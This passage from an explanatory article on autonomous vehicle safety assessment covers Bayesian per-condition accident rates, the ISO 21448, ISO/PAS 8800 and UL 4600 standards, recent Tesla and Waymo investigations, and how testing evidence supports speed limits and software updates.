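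A mileage total also doesn't show where the car drove. In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) keeps a separate accident rate for each operating condition and updates the operational profile as miles accumulate.

His invented example has five conditions, and the worst is expected to make up 10% of driving. Five cars then drive 500 miles without an accident, 127 of them in the worst condition. The estimated accident rate in that condition falls from 0.66% to 0.47% per mile, but its estimated share of driving rises from 10% to 23%. The expected overall rate therefore rises from about 0.229% to 0.245%, even though there were no accidents. A calculation that uses only the total mileage gives a more favourable result, because it treats all miles as equally dangerous.

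The higher figure is right if customers chose the roads, because the worst condition is then more common than expected. If test engineers sent the cars there on purpose, the miles don't reflect normal use, so the profile should stay as it was and the expected rate falls to about 0.195%.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue that any method of testing should end in a defensible estimate of the remaining risk, which they define as the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from normal use. Testing every scenario on a list doesn't provide this, because the list leaves out how often each scenario occurs and how often the car fails in it. They accept that testing alone can't prove extremely low failure rates, and they regard choosing suitable prior evidence and an acceptable failure rate per scenario as unsolved problems.

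Component evidence is probably most useful for deciding whether a car is ready for limited road use. Engineers can then use the road miles to test the links in the component argument. If the argument predicts one collision per million kilometres and the fleet has three in the first 100,000, at least one premise is false, and engineers should look for it before they adjust any rates.

### What the standards require

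ISO 21448, which became a full international standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough, as when a working detector misses a pedestrian in low sun. It defines "safety of the intended functionality" as the absence of unreasonable risk from such hazards. Developers have to identify the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, set acceptance criteria, test known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. Vaicenavicius and colleagues summarise the process as a loop in which developers modify the design until it meets the acceptance criterion.

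ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle, show that their data suit the intended conditions, and support the result with an assurance argument. The 2023 edition of UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case covering the whole operational design domain (ODD). It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during use that would show if a claim in the safety case were false.

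None of the three standards sets a maximum miss rate for pedestrians at night or in fog, so the manufacturer has to propose and defend one. A regional rate with an upper bound can serve as evidence under all three, and a threshold on that rate is a natural performance indicator. But a reader can't tell from a car's compliance with ISO 21448 how often its detector fails in fog.

### Failures concentrated in one condition

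In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system that a human must supervise. The agency had identified four crashes in which a car using the system entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. In one, the car killed a pedestrian.

Four crashes don't give a rate without the distance driven in such conditions, but they show how a table of regions can miss a problem. Low sun would usually be counted as "clear daylight", as would the shadow that misled TaxiNet. To reveal a weakness in these conditions, a test would need separate regions for glare, fog and dust, with glare defined by the sun's angle to the camera. It would also need approaches that begin in good visibility and enter poor visibility, and a record of how soon the system detected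 the loss of visibility.

Sometimes the relevant condition is a type of object. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software of about 1,200 robotaxis because the cars could hit gates, chains and similar barriers. Dividing the test data by weather or light would not isolate these barriers. Testers would need a region for thin barriers across the lane, and labels for objects that many datasets don't annotate. They would also have to record the detector's output, because a collision alone doesn't show whether the car failed to detect the chain or detected it and drove on.

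Finding such a weakness takes much less data than ruling it out. If a car failed to stop for 5% of chains, testers who thought to try chains would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in 59 independent approaches.

### Uses that need less proof

A rate that is too uncertain for a safety claim can still help engineers make decisions, especially when a mistake would cause inconvenience rather than danger.

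Restricting the ODD is the simplest example. If a detector misses 4 of 40 obstacles in fog, the sample is too small to give a precise miss rate, but the manufacturer has good reason to exclude fog. If the true rate turns out to be low, it has lost some business. The manufacturer must still fully prove its claim about the remaining conditions, including that the car recognises fog.

Regional rates can also help a team decide where to collect more data. The region that contributes most to the overall upper bound is a sensible first choice, because more data there can lower the bound most. How a team spreads its tests also determines which faults it finds. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues show that neither natural driving nor a list of scenarios is always better.

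| Fault | Chance of missing it in natural driving | Chance of missing it with 100 tests per type |
|---|---|---|
| In a type that makes up 0.1% of driving, fails 10% of the time | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| In a type that makes up 20% of driving, fails 0.1% of the time | 14% | 90% |

The second fault causes twice as many failures on the road, and the list of scenarios will probably miss it. A team can guard against both faults by dividing its tests between the two methods.

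Engineers can use the rates to set run-time limits, such as a maximum speed, that apply while the car is driving. Suppose a car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, starts braking when it detects an obstacle within 60 metres, and makes ten estimates a second. At 20 metres a second it needs 33 metres to stop, which leaves 13 chances to detect the obstacle. At 15 metres a second it needs 19 metres and has 27 chances. Its last useful estimate also comes about 20 metres from the obstacle instead of 34, and most detectors do better at the shorter distance. An engineer who knows only that the detector is worse at night than by day can therefore justify a lower speed limit at night.

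After deployment, developers can use new data to revise both the rates and the profile, as in Popov's method. A change to the network is harder to account for, because the new version may be better on average but worse in one region. Running both versions on the same regional test sets shows where they differ, although the sets become less useful each time developers use them to choose between versions.

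Even slight doubt that a new version is as safe as the old one reduces how much the old version's road miles can support its safety case. Zhao, Salako and colleagues consider a version that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality and a successor that is probably no worse. If the assessor is certain that the successor is no worse, it needs no further miles to support the same claim. At 99% confidence, it must drive about 19 million miles itself, and at 80%, about 170 million, more than twice as many as the first version needed.

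An argument built from components is easier to update. If only the detector in the braking example changes, engineers have to repeat the tests in the last row of the premise table, starting with the regions where the new version did worse. The obstacle counts and the brake analysis remain valid, unless the new detector is slower and the car makes fewer estimates before it has to brake.
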